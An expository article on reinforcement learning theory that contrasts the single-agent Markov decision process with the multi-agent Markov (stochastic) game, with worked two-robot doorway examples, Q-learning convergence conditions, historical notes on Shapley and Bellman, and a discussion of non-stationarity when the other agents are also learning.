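# Single-agent and multi-agent reinforcement learning: the Markov decision process and the Markov game compared

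## The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error. The agent might be a robot, a trading program or a player of a game. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It aims to collect as much reward as it can over time. Most of the theory is based on one model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which a single agent acts in an environment whose rules stay fixed. Richard Bellman described the MDP in a 1957 paper, and its central equation, the Bellman equation, is named after him.

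Many problems involve more than one agent, such as robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction, or bidders at an auction. They are usually modeled as a Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. All the agents act at once, the next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward function. The definition differs from that of an MDP by little more than an index on the actions and rewards, but the theorems differ a great deal because of a few properties of the MDP that are easy to use without noticing.

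### The five parts of the model

An MDP is a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$.

- $S$ is the set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself.
- $A$ is the set of actions. In the basic theory both sets are finite.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For each pair $(s, a)$ these probabilities add up to 1.
- $R(s, a)$ is the average immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$.
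- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value.

Suppose a robot stands in front of a doorway. On each step, a shutter blocks the doorway with probability 1/4, regardless of what the robot does, and the robot cannot see the shutter before it acts. The robot can either go or wait. If it goes and the doorway is clear, it passes through, earns 2, and the episode ends. If it goes and the shutter is down, it bumps into the shutter, loses 1, and stays where it is. If it waits, it earns 0 and stays where it is.

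There are two states, "at the door" and "through". "Through" leads only to itself, with reward 0. Sutton and Barto use such a state in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* so that a model that runs forever can also represent tasks that end. At the door, the action "go" leads through with probability 3/4 and back to the door with probability 1/4, and its average reward is $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 1.25$. The action "wait" always leads back to the door, with reward 0. Let $\gamma = 0.9$.

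The shutter and the robot's own motors are part of the environment, because Sutton and Barto place anything the agent cannot change at will outside the agent. This holds even if the agent knows exactly how the shutter works, since the boundary depends only on what the agent controls.

The discount factor $\gamma$ keeps the discounted sum of rewards finite even when the process never ends. A reward of 1 on every step forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues after the current move. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot's errand would then have a one in ten chance of being cancelled at each step.

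The word "Markov" refers to a condition on $T$. Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, write it as

$$P[s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \dots, s_0, a_0] = P[s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t].$$

Under the Markov property, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next once the present state and action are known. Sutton and Barto point out that this restricts the state more than the world, since the state must include everything about the past that matters for the future. Suppose the shutter came down on exactly every fourth step instead of at random. "At the door" would no longer be enough as a state, because a robot could predict the shutter by counting steps. Adding the count to the state restores the Markov property. It also makes the problem easier, because the robot can go on the clear steps, for a value of 2, and wait on the blocked one, for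 a value of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, without ever bumping into the shutter.

### Policies and values

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it may depend on the entire history and may randomise. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. A stationary policy is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state.

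The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from some step onward, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$. It is a random quantity, so policies compete on its average. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return of an agent that takes $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For a stationary policy each determines the other:

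$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

For the robot that always goes, the value $V$ of standing at the door satisfies $V = 1.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 \times V$. $V$ appears on both sides because one attempt in four returns the robot to where it started. Solving gives $V = 1.25/0.775 = 1.613$. A robot that waits one step and then always goes gets $0.9 \times 1.613 = 1.452$, since waiting gives no reward and delays the later rewards. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every step gets 1.429, and one that waits forever gets 0.

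### The Bellman optimality equation

Comparing policies one by one works for a door. It is hopeless in general: with 20 states and 4 actions there are $4^{20}$ deterministic stationary policies, about 1.1 trillion. Bellman's equation avoids the enumeration by characterising the best achievable value directly. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest expected return that any policy at all can achieve from $s$. Then

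$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big] \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The expression in brackets is the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$. At the door, it is 1.613 for "go" and 1.452 for "wait". The larger, 1.613, is the same value used to compute both, so the equation holds.

An equation with its unknown on both sides might have no solution, or several. To rule that out, treat the right-hand side as an operator $B$, a procedure that takes any guess $V$ at the values and returns a new guess $BV$. Let $\|V - W\|$ be the largest gap, over all states, between two guesses $V$ and $W$. For every state $s$,

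$$|(BV)(s) - (BW)(s)| \;\le\; \max_a \,\gamma \Big| \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(V(s') - W(s')\big) \Big| \;\le\; \gamma\, \|V - W\|.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because two maxima over the same actions differ by at most the largest difference between matching entries, and the rewards cancel in each difference. The right-hand inequality holds because $T$ takes a weighted average of the gaps, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. So $B$ is a $\gamma$-contraction, meaning each application multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most $\gamma$.

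The fixed point is unique: if $B$ leaves both $V$ and $W$ unchanged, then $\|V - W\| \le \gamma \|V - W\|$, so $V = W$ because $\gamma < 1$. Banach's fixed-point theorem shows that a fixed point exists and that repeatedly applying $B$ converges to it from any start.

Applying $B$ repeatedly in every state, starting from any values, is also an algorithm, called value iteration. After $k$ rounds the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. For rewards between 0 and 1, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, state the bound as $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. This guarantees an error below 0.01 after 66 rounds with $\gamma = 0.9$ and after 917 with $\gamma = 0.99$, so more far-sighted agents need more computation. If iteration stops when the values are off by at most $\varepsilon$, a policy that picks the best-looking action in each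 state can fall short of the optimum by up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $18\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.9$.

At the door, starting from 0 gives 1.25, then 1.531, 1.595 and 1.609. Convergence is much faster than guaranteed because "go" returns the robot to the door only a quarter of the time, so each round multiplies the error by $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$. Starting from 10 makes the door's value so high that "wait" gives the maximum for seventeen rounds, and the value falls by a tenth in each. After that, "go" gives the maximum and the value converges to 1.613. The starting value affects the intermediate values and the number of rounds needed, but not the limit.

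### Why one fixed action per state is enough

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) identifies two seemingly obvious properties of the Bellman equation and attributes nearly every difficulty of the multi-agent case to the failure of one or the other.

Given the optimal values $V^*(s')$ of the successor states, the agent can choose its action in each state separately, because those values already account for its choices in other states. These choices don't conflict, since a better action in one state can only raise the values of the states that lead to it. In the problem with 20 states and 4 actions, each round of value iteration therefore compares 80 numbers instead of about a trillion policies. This separation depends on the agent controlling every choice that enters the equation.

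An agent also never needs to randomise. If it picks an action with probabilities $p(a)$ and acts optimally afterwards, its expected return is $\sum_a p(a)\, Q^*(s,a)$. This is a weighted average of the action values, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and a single action always attains the maximum. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between waiting and going on the first step, and always goes after that, gets 1.532, halfway between 1.452 for waiting and 1.613 for going. Randomising does no harm only when the actions being mixed tie for best. If the shutter blocked two steps in three, going would be worth 0, the same as waiting, and every mixture of the two would be optimal.

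Together these properties yield the main structural theorem about MDPs. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, prove it in a strong form: some stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state at once, even against rivals that randomise and remember the whole past. A short argument shows why memory is useless. Let $V$ be the fixed point of $B$. Whatever action a policy takes in $s$, for whatever reason, the immediate reward plus the discounted $V$ of the next state averages at most $V(s)$. Apply this at every step along the way, and for any number of steps $n$,

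$$V(s_0) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1}\big] + \gamma^n\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_n)\big].$$

As $n$ grows the last term vanishes, so no policy earns more than $V(s_0)$. If a policy takes a maximising action in each state, every inequality becomes an equality and the policy earns exactly $V(s_0)$. The fixed point $V$ is therefore $V^*$, and this policy, which is stationary and deterministic, attains it.

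### Learning when $T$ and $R$ are unknown

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities and the rewards. A robot in front of an unfamiliar door has neither. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in his 1989 doctoral thesis, estimates $Q^*$ from experience alone. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent changes one entry of a table:

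$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\, Q(s,a) + \alpha \big[ r + \gamma \max_b Q(s', b) \big].$$

The bracket is a one-sample estimate of the right-hand side of Bellman's equation, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old entry moves towards it. The update takes the maximum over next actions regardless of what the agent does next, so the agent can experiment freely while it learns the values of the best policy.

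Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The rewards are bounded, and the table holds a separate entry for every state and action.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The learning rates lie between 0 and 1, and for each pair $(s,a)$, the rates $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ that the agent uses on its successive tries satisfy $\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty$ and $\sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty$.
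- The next state follows a fixed law that depends only on the current state and action, and so does the mean reward.

The door example shows how easily an agent can stop trying an action that it needs to try infinitely often. Suppose the table starts at 0, $\alpha = 0.5$, and the robot bumps on its first attempt. The entry for "go" falls to $-0.5$ while "wait" stays at 0. A robot that always takes the action with the higher entry now waits, receives 0, and keeps waiting forever, although going is worth 1.613. One more attempt with a clear doorway would have raised "go" to 0.75. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that requiring infinitely many tries is a strong condition, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one.

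The learning rates must shrink, but not too fast. Their sum must be infinite, so that the agent can recover from any bad start, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies out. A rate of $1/(i+1)$ on the $i$-th try meets both conditions. A constant rate of 0.1 fails the second, so the estimate keeps fluctuating with each new outcome. Watkins and Dayan also show that the theorem holds without discounting if the process is certain to end eventually.

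More recent work has mostly refined this result. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved convergence in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof covers the update practitioners mostly use, where the learning rate depends on the overall time step and not on a separate count for each state–action pair. However, it assumes that the agent gathers its data with one fixed policy, under which every pair remains reachable from every other and the process does not fall into a rigid cycle.

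### The assumption that the rules never change

Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning converges depends on the transition and reward distributions staying fixed. They imagine each step of experience written on a card, with its state, action, reward and next state, and stack the cards into a deck. Drawing from the deck in a particular way, with the learning rates as the probabilities of accepting a card, defines an artificial MDP. The Q-learning table after $n$ steps holds exactly the optimal action values of this MDP. As the deck grows, the artificial MDP's transition probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real problem, so its optimal values do too. This follows from an averaging argument, which works because every card for a given state and action is a draw from the same distribution.

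Suppose the robot has learned its door well, and the shutter then starts to block three steps in four. Going now earns $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 = -0.25$ on average, and a robot that keeps going gets $-0.25/0.325 = -0.77$. Waiting forever is worth 0, so waiting is now optimal, but the table still holds 1.613 for going. With a learning rate of $1/(i+1)$, a robot that has chosen to go a thousand times gives each new bump a weight of about one in a thousand. The shrinking rates that secured convergence now slow the correction.

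Some changes in the rules are harmless. If the shutter's rate follows a timetable, the time can go into the state, as the step count did earlier, and the enlarged problem has fixed rules again. Changes that fade away are also harmless. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) proves that Q-learning still converges to $Q^*$ when the rewards and transitions that the agent experiences differ from the true ones by errors that shrink to zero. The theory does not cover changes that persist and that the state does not record. The literature, including *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), calls an MDP with such changing rules non-stationary. The term describes the environment here, whereas a stationary policy is a property of the agent.

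A shutter does not adapt to the robot's behaviour, but another learner may. Littman concluded that MDP theory has no place for other adaptive agents because it assumes a stationary environment. They can be modelled only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour.

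## The Markov game: joint actions and a reward for each agent

A Markov game keeps the structure of the MDP but gives each adaptive agent its own actions and rewards. A second robot at the door, unlike the shutter, is then modeled as an agent instead of as part of the environment.

### The two definitions side by side

For $n$ agents, the parts of the two models line up as follows.

| | MDP | Markov game |
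|---|---|---|
| Agents | one | $n$ |
| States | $S$ | $S$ |
| Actions | $A$ | $A = A_1 \times \cdots \times A_n$ |
| Transitions | $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for an action $a$ | $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ |
| Rewards | $R(s, a)$ | $R_1(s, a), \dots, R_n(s, a)$ |
| Discount factor | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |

The set $A_i$ contains agent $i$'s actions. A joint action lists one action per agent, and the product $A_1 \times \cdots \times A_n$ is the set of all joint actions. The next state and every agent's reward depend on the whole joint action, so agent 1 can take the same action in the same state twice and do well once and badly the other time because agent 2 acted differently. Garrido-Merchán traces everything hard about multi-agent reinforcement learning to the two changed rows, actions and rewards.

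The Markov property still holds in a Markov game, with the joint action replacing the single agent's action. The current state and one agent's own action are generally not enough to predict the next state.

Definitions of the Markov game vary slightly. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, adds a probability distribution over starting states and defines a variant that lasts exactly $H$ steps. In this variant, $\gamma$ may equal 1 because a finite sum of rewards cannot diverge, and stationary policies are typically not optimal because the best behaviour usually depends on how many steps remain.

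Each agent has a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$, and the policies together form the joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$. Every agent has its own value function, and each value function depends on everybody's policy:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi_1(a_1 \mid s) \cdots \pi_n(a_n \mid s) \Big[ R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i^{\pi}(s') \Big].$$

The probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual action probabilities because each agent draws its action independently. Garrido-Merchán points out that this follows from how the agents randomise and that the game itself does not require it. Two robots that both see the same coin could agree that one goes on heads and the other on tails, and no pair of separate coins can reproduce that behaviour.

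### Two robots at a door

Two robots now stand in front of the doorway, and there is no shutter. On each step, each robot either goes or waits. If only one goes, it gets 2, the other gets 1, and the episode ends. If both go, they collide, each gets $-1$, and both stay where they are. If both wait, each gets 0 and both stay. As before, $\gamma = 0.9$. In each cell below, robot 1's reward comes first.

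| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes** | $-1, -1$; both stay | $2, 1$; episode ends |
| **Robot 1 waits** | $1, 2$; episode ends | $0, 0$; both stay |

Here $S$ contains "at the door" and "through", and $A_1$ and $A_2$ both contain "go" and "wait", so there are four joint actions. $T$ is deterministic, so any randomness must come from the robots' choices of action.

Suppose robot 1 always goes. If robot 2 always waits, robot 1's value is 2. If robot 2 also always goes, the two collide on every step, and robot 1's value is $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$. In the MDP, "always go" had a single value, 1.613, but in the Markov game its value is defined only once robot 2's policy is also specified.

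If both robots toss a fair coin on every step, the four joint actions are equally likely. Robot 1 then gets $(-1 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5$ on average per step, and half the time both robots are still at the door afterwards. So robot 1's value satisfies $V = 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times V$, which gives 0.909. Robot 2 has the same value by symmetry.

### Who moves when, and who sees what

The definition assumes that the agents move simultaneously, meaning that each commits to its action without knowing what the others are choosing on the same step. They need not act at the same instant. $T$ and the reward functions determine what happens when the choices clash. In Littman's soccer game, played on a four-by-five grid, both players pick a move at once and the game then carries out the two moves in random order. A player that tries to enter the other's square stays where it is, and the ball goes to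 the other player. The random order and the collision rule are part of the transition function, and neither player controls them.

The definition also assumes that all agents see the state. Both robots know they are at the door, and both soccer players know where everyone is and who has the ball. When agents have only private observations, game theorists use a more general model, the partially observable stochastic game.

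Usually the agents also see which joint action they have just taken. A stationary policy does not use this information, but a policy with memory can. For example, a robot might wait for one step after every collision.

The definition of a Markov game, like that of an MDP, does not specify whether the agents know $T$ and the reward functions. Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, find that the need for this knowledge is one of the main differences between game-theoretic and reinforcement learning algorithms. Most game-theoretic algorithms need the whole model, while the learning algorithms use observed transitions and rewards.

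### Special cases

With $n = 1$ the joint action is a single action, there is one reward function, and the Markov game is an MDP. A game with more agents also reduces to an MDP if all but one of them have only a single action in every state. If robot 2 could only wait, for example, robot 1 would face an MDP whose optimal action is "go", with value 2. If the remaining agent also has only one action in every state, the game is a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states without any decisions. Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* treats both Markov chains and MDPs as special cases of stochastic games.

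A Markov game with a single state is a repeated matrix game, in which each agent picks one action, a table like the one above gives the payoffs, and the agents then face the same table again. Bowling and Veloso describe the Markov game as a merger of two simpler models, the MDP with one agent and many states, and the matrix game with many agents and one state. Each state of a Markov game has its own payoff table, and the joint action determines both the payoffs and which table comes next.

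The door game is nearly of this kind, because "at the door" is the only state in which anything happens. But its table lists only immediate rewards. If both robots wait, they get 0 now and are still free to go at the next step, and the table doesn't include the value of that option.

Garrido-Merchán identifies one-state Markov games with repeated games only under stationary policies. Players in a repeated game often react to earlier moves, for instance by punishing an opponent, whereas a stationary policy in a one-state game uses the same action probabilities at every step. Making the whole history of joint actions the state lets policies depend on earlier moves, and turns any repeated game in which the players see each other's moves into a Markov game. But the number of states grows quickly. Two robots with two actions each can produce $4^{10}$ histories in ten steps, a little over a million.

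The last special case is the turn-based game, in which only one agent chooses in each state. Chess and backgammon are examples. In *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, each state has an owner, and an MDP is the case where one player owns every state in which there is a choice. A turn-based game can be written as a Markov game in which the state records whose turn it is and every other agent has a single action in that state.

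The difficulty at the door would disappear if the robots took turns. The robot whose turn comes first can go without risking a collision, and it earns 2. If it waits, it gets 0.9 if the other robot goes next, or at most $0.81 \times 2 = 1.62$ if the other robot also waits. So it should go at once, whatever the other robot would do. Littman observes that in games with alternating turns, such as backgammon and tic-tac-toe, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as the best randomised one. This isn't always true when the players move at the same time.

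### Three kinds of reward

The definition does not specify how the agents' reward functions relate to one another. Bowling and Veloso sort Markov games by that relation into the same classes that game theorists use for matrix games.

- In a **team game**, all agents have the same reward function, $R_1 = R_2 = \cdots = R_n$. What is good for one is good for all.
- In a **zero-sum game**, there are two agents and $R_2 = -R_1$. Whatever one gains, the other loses.
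- In a **general-sum game**, the reward functions can be anything. Team games and zero-sum games are strictly speaking included, though in practice people mostly use the term for games that are neither.

A game's class depends only on its rewards, so two games with the same states, actions and transitions can belong to different classes. The distinction doesn't apply to a single agent, which has no other agent's rewards to compare with its own.

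The restriction to two agents in the zero-sum class matters because, among three agents whose rewards add up to zero, two may share an interest at the expense of the third. Any two-agent game can be turned into a three-agent zero-sum game by adding a dummy agent that has only one action and receives minus the total of the other two agents' rewards. In the door example, the dummy would get $-3$ when one robot goes, 2 when they collide, and 0 when both wait. The two robots still face the same problem, so the zero sum doesn't make it easier.

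A two-agent game whose rewards always add up to a nonzero constant $c$ is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Subtracting $c/2$ from each agent's reward on every step lowers every value by $c/(2(1-\gamma))$ and doesn't change how policies compare.

The door game defined above is general-sum. The robots' rewards add up to 3, $-2$ or 0 depending on the joint action, so the game has no constant sum. The rewards are not identical either, because each robot would rather be the one that goes. But both robots would rather have one go and the other wait, whichever goes, than collide or both wait.

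The team version gives each robot the sum of the two original rewards, which is 3 if exactly one goes, $-2$ if both go, and 0 if both wait. The states, actions and transitions stay the same. For any joint policy, the new value is the sum of the two old ones, so two robots that toss fair coins now each get 1.818, twice 0.909. Which robot goes no longer affects either one's reward, as long as exactly one does, but they still have to coordinate without seeing each other's choice.

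### How fast the joint actions multiply

The number of joint actions is the product of the sizes of the individual action sets. If each agent can move north, south, east or west, or stand still, as in Littman's soccer game, two agents have $5 \times 5 = 25$ joint actions, three have 125, and ten have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$. With ten agents, $T$ defines a probability distribution over next states for each of these joint actions in every state, and each of the ten reward functions defines a number.

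For ten agents with five actions each, stationary policies need only 50 probabilities per state. Anything that needs an entry for each joint action becomes much larger, especially a table of action values $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The soccer game has 760 states: 20 squares for one player, 19 for the other, and two possibilities for who has the ball. A Q-learning table needs 3,800 entries if it covers only the player's own actions and 19,000 if it covers both players' actions. Littman trained learners of both kinds.

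The number of states often grows with the number of agents as well. If the state includes the position of every robot, ten robots on a grid of 20 squares, with no two on the same square, can be arranged in about 670 billion ways.

Papers on multi-agent learning often state as a general fact that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, a blog post from the Edinburgh research group UoE Agents, Stefano Albrecht objects that this is true when each new agent adds its own actions, as a robot does, but not when the agents divide up an existing problem.

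Albrecht's example is a power plant with 1,000 control variables, each of which can take $k$ values. A single controller chooses among $k^{1000}$ actions. Now divide the variables equally among $N$ agents. Each agent chooses among $k^{1000/N}$ actions, and the number of joint actions is

$$\big(k^{1000/N}\big)^N = k^{1000},$$

which does not depend on $N$. With $k = 2$ and 100 agents, each agent sets ten variables and has 1,024 actions, a manageable number. The plant as a whole still has $2^{1000}$ joint actions, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, exactly as it had with one controller. In exchange for the smaller action sets, the agents now have to find a way to coordinate their choices.

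A single controller that steers all ten robots has 9.8 million actions to choose from, the same as the number of joint actions when each robot is a separate agent. The number depends on how many robots there are to control, whether one agent or ten control them.

### An older model than the MDP

Shapley (1953) introduced the Markov game in *Stochastic Games*, four years before Bellman's (1957) *A Markovian decision process*, though textbooks usually present the MDP first and the Markov game as its extension. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game.

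Shapley's version was narrower than the modern one. It had two players with opposite rewards, and play was certain to end eventually. The chance of stopping reduced the weight of later rewards, as $\gamma$ does now. Shapley also proved that such games have a solution in stationary policies.

Bellman's paper had a more practical origin. It studied a recurrence relation that came up in equipment replacement, a problem with no opponent, which Stuart Dreyfus was working on at the RAND Corporation.

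Once the theory of MDPs had developed, it began to influence the theory of games. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* drops Shapley's condition that play must end and gives a convergent algorithm for the resulting games. According to its abstract, the game reduces to a Markovian decision process when one player is a dummy, and the work extends known results on such processes to games.

In 1994 Littman brought the Markov game to reinforcement learning, along with a version of Q-learning for two players with opposite rewards. The idea came from "sumo", a video game designed by his mentor, David Ackley. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that it became clear Q-learning would not find a good strategy for the game, because a player needs some random behaviour to fake out the opponent.

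Littman thought Markov games had been developed as a generalisation of MDPs and learned only later that the games came first. Shapley's 1953 results already covered the convergence of value iteration in the more general setting of games. The retrospective states that "MDPs are a restriction of Markov/stochastic games!" Farina's lecture notes still say that Shapley introduced the model as a generalisation of the MDP. Markov games do generalise MDPs, but Shapley could not have introduced them that way because the MDP came later.

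The name "Markov game" wasn't new in 1994. *Continuous Time Markov Games* (1978) uses it and credits the concept to Shapley, and Albrecht found it in papers from as early as the 1960s. The name appeals to reinforcement learning researchers because it resembles "Markov decision process" and makes the Markov assumption explicit. Game theorists mostly kept the older name, "stochastic game".

Littman now wishes the 1994 paper had said "stochastic games". Albrecht also recommends that name, because it is the original, and suggests that authors who prefer "Markov game" at least mention "stochastic game" so that newcomers see the connection.

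## When other agents can be treated as part of the environment

Littman concluded that MDP theory can accommodate other agents only if their behaviour is fixed, but people still use single-agent methods in games. According to Garrido-Merchán, the most common reduction in practice is to ignore the game and run a separate single-agent algorithm, such as Q-learning, for each agent. An agent trained this way is called an independent learner.

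1. Other agents affect agent $i$ only through the next state and through agent $i$'s reward.
2. Averaging those effects over what the others do gives agent $i$ an ordinary $T$ and an ordinary $R$.
3. A problem with an ordinary $T$ and $R$ is an MDP, so single-agent algorithms apply, along with their guarantees.

In a Markov game, other agents' actions enter only $T$ and $R_i$. Averaging over those actions is exact if the other agents' policies are fixed and depend only on the current state, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

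### Averaging over fixed policies

Suppose every agent except $i$ follows a fixed stationary policy. Let $a_{-i}$ stand for the others' actions, and let $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ be the probability that they choose those actions in state $s$. Then define

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

$$\bar R_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

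The induced MDP of agent $i$ consists of the states $S$, the actions $A_i$, the discount factor $\gamma$, and the transition and reward functions averaged over the other agents' actions. It has the Markov property because the other agents draw new actions at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state $s$.

The induced MDP also gives the right values. In the equation for $V_i^\pi$ in the Markov game, split the sum over joint actions into a sum over $a_i$ and a sum over $a_{-i}$. The inner sum produces exactly the two averages above:

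$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \Big[ \bar R_i(s,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_i(s' \mid s,a_i)\, V_i^{\pi}(s') \Big].$$

This is the equation for the value of $\pi_i$ in the induced MDP, and it has only one solution. So $\pi_i$ has the same value in the game as in the induced MDP, and an optimal policy of the induced MDP achieves the highest value agent $i$ can get against the other agents' fixed policies. Game theorists call such a policy a best response. Because a best response solves an MDP, at least one is stationary and deterministic, even when the other agents randomise.

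Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proves a somewhat stronger version. The match extends to whole trajectories and holds for every policy that agent $i$ bases on its own history of states and actions. The other agents may coordinate, as long as the probabilities of their combined actions depend only on the current state.

Suppose robot 2 goes with probability 0.25 on every step at the door. If robot 1 goes, it earns $0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 = 1.25$ on average and stays at the door with probability 0.25, just as it does with the shutter. If robot 1 always goes, it therefore gets 1.613, as before, and cannot tell robot 2 from a shutter. Waiting differs from the shutter case because robot 2 may pass through and leave robot 1 with a reward of 1. Always going is still the best response, since always waiting gets $0.25/0.325 = 0.769$ and waiting once and then always going gets $0.25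 + 0.9 \times 0.75 \times 1.613 = 1.339$.

If robot 2 instead goes with probability 0.75, always going is worth $-0.25/0.325 = -0.769$ to robot 1, and always waiting is worth $0.75/0.775 = 0.968$. For a general probability $q$, the two values are $(2-3q)/(1-0.9q)$ and $q/(0.1+0.9q)$.

| Robot 2 goes with probability | Robot 1 always goes | Robot 1 always waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.613 | 0.769 |
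| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 0.75 | −0.769 | 0.968 |
| 1 | −10 | 1 |

Robot 1's best response changes at one half, where all of its options have the same value, 0.909. Robot 1's problem therefore has a well-defined solution for each policy of robot 2, but no single solution is optimal against all of them.

### Partners with a memory

Many sensible policies depend on more than the current state. Suppose robot 2 strictly alternates between going and waiting and is equally likely to start with either, and robot 1 cannot tell which comes first. Robot 2 goes on half of all steps, so averaging over steps gives $q = 0.5$ and a value of 0.909 for any policy. But always going actually earns 1.4 on average. Half the time robot 2 starts by waiting, and robot 1 passes through for 2. Otherwise they collide, but robot 2 is certain to wait on the next step, so the sequence is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$.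 If robot 1 could see where robot 2 was in its cycle, it would earn 1.5 on average by waiting whenever robot 2 was about to go.

As with the shutter that follows a timetable, the solution is to add the missing information to the state. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The strategy tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so its opponent can predict what it will do next and faces an MDP with two states, "about to cooperate" and "about to defect". With $\gamma = 0.6$, the best response is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which is worth 7.81, compared with 7.5 for always cooperating. With $\gamma = 0.8$, always cooperating is better, at 15 compared with 13.9.

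Tit-for-tat remembers only its opponent's last move, so the opponent knows what is in its memory. When agent $i$ cannot see the other agents' memory, it faces a partially observable MDP, in which part of the state is hidden and the agent has to infer it from what it has seen. The transition rules are still fixed, but a policy based only on the visible state may no longer be good enough.

### Partners that learn

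A learning agent can be thought of as an agent with a very large memory. Robot 2's Q-table determines how it acts, and every reward changes the table. If robot 1 could include that table in its own state, its environment would have fixed rules again, because robot 2's update rule does not change. But robot 1 cannot see the table, and including it would make the state enormous.

If the other agents update their policies only between episodes, each episode has its own induced MDP. Agent $i$ therefore faces a sequence of different MDPs, even though the Markov game stays the same. This is multi-agent non-stationarity, also called the moving target problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from single-agent non-stationarity, where the environment itself changes, and adds that the multi-agent effect grows as the agents know less about each other's policies.

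A change in the other agent's policy undermines the convergence proof for Q-learning. Watkins and Dayan's proof treats experience as a deck of cards, and it requires all the cards for a given state and action to come from the same distribution. Suppose robot 1 tries each action 100 times while robot 2 goes with probability 0.25, and 100 more times after robot 2 has switched to 0.75. If all the cards count equally, the deck describes a partner that goes with probability 0.5, a policy robot 2 never followed. Both actions are equally good against that partner, but against robot 2's current policy, going loses 0.769 and waiting earns 0.968.

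The robots can fail to coordinate even if each solves its induced MDP perfectly. Suppose both start by always waiting. The best response to a partner that waits is to go, so both switch and collide. The best response to a partner that goes is to wait, so both switch back. The cycle repeats because each robot responds optimally to its partner's previous policy.

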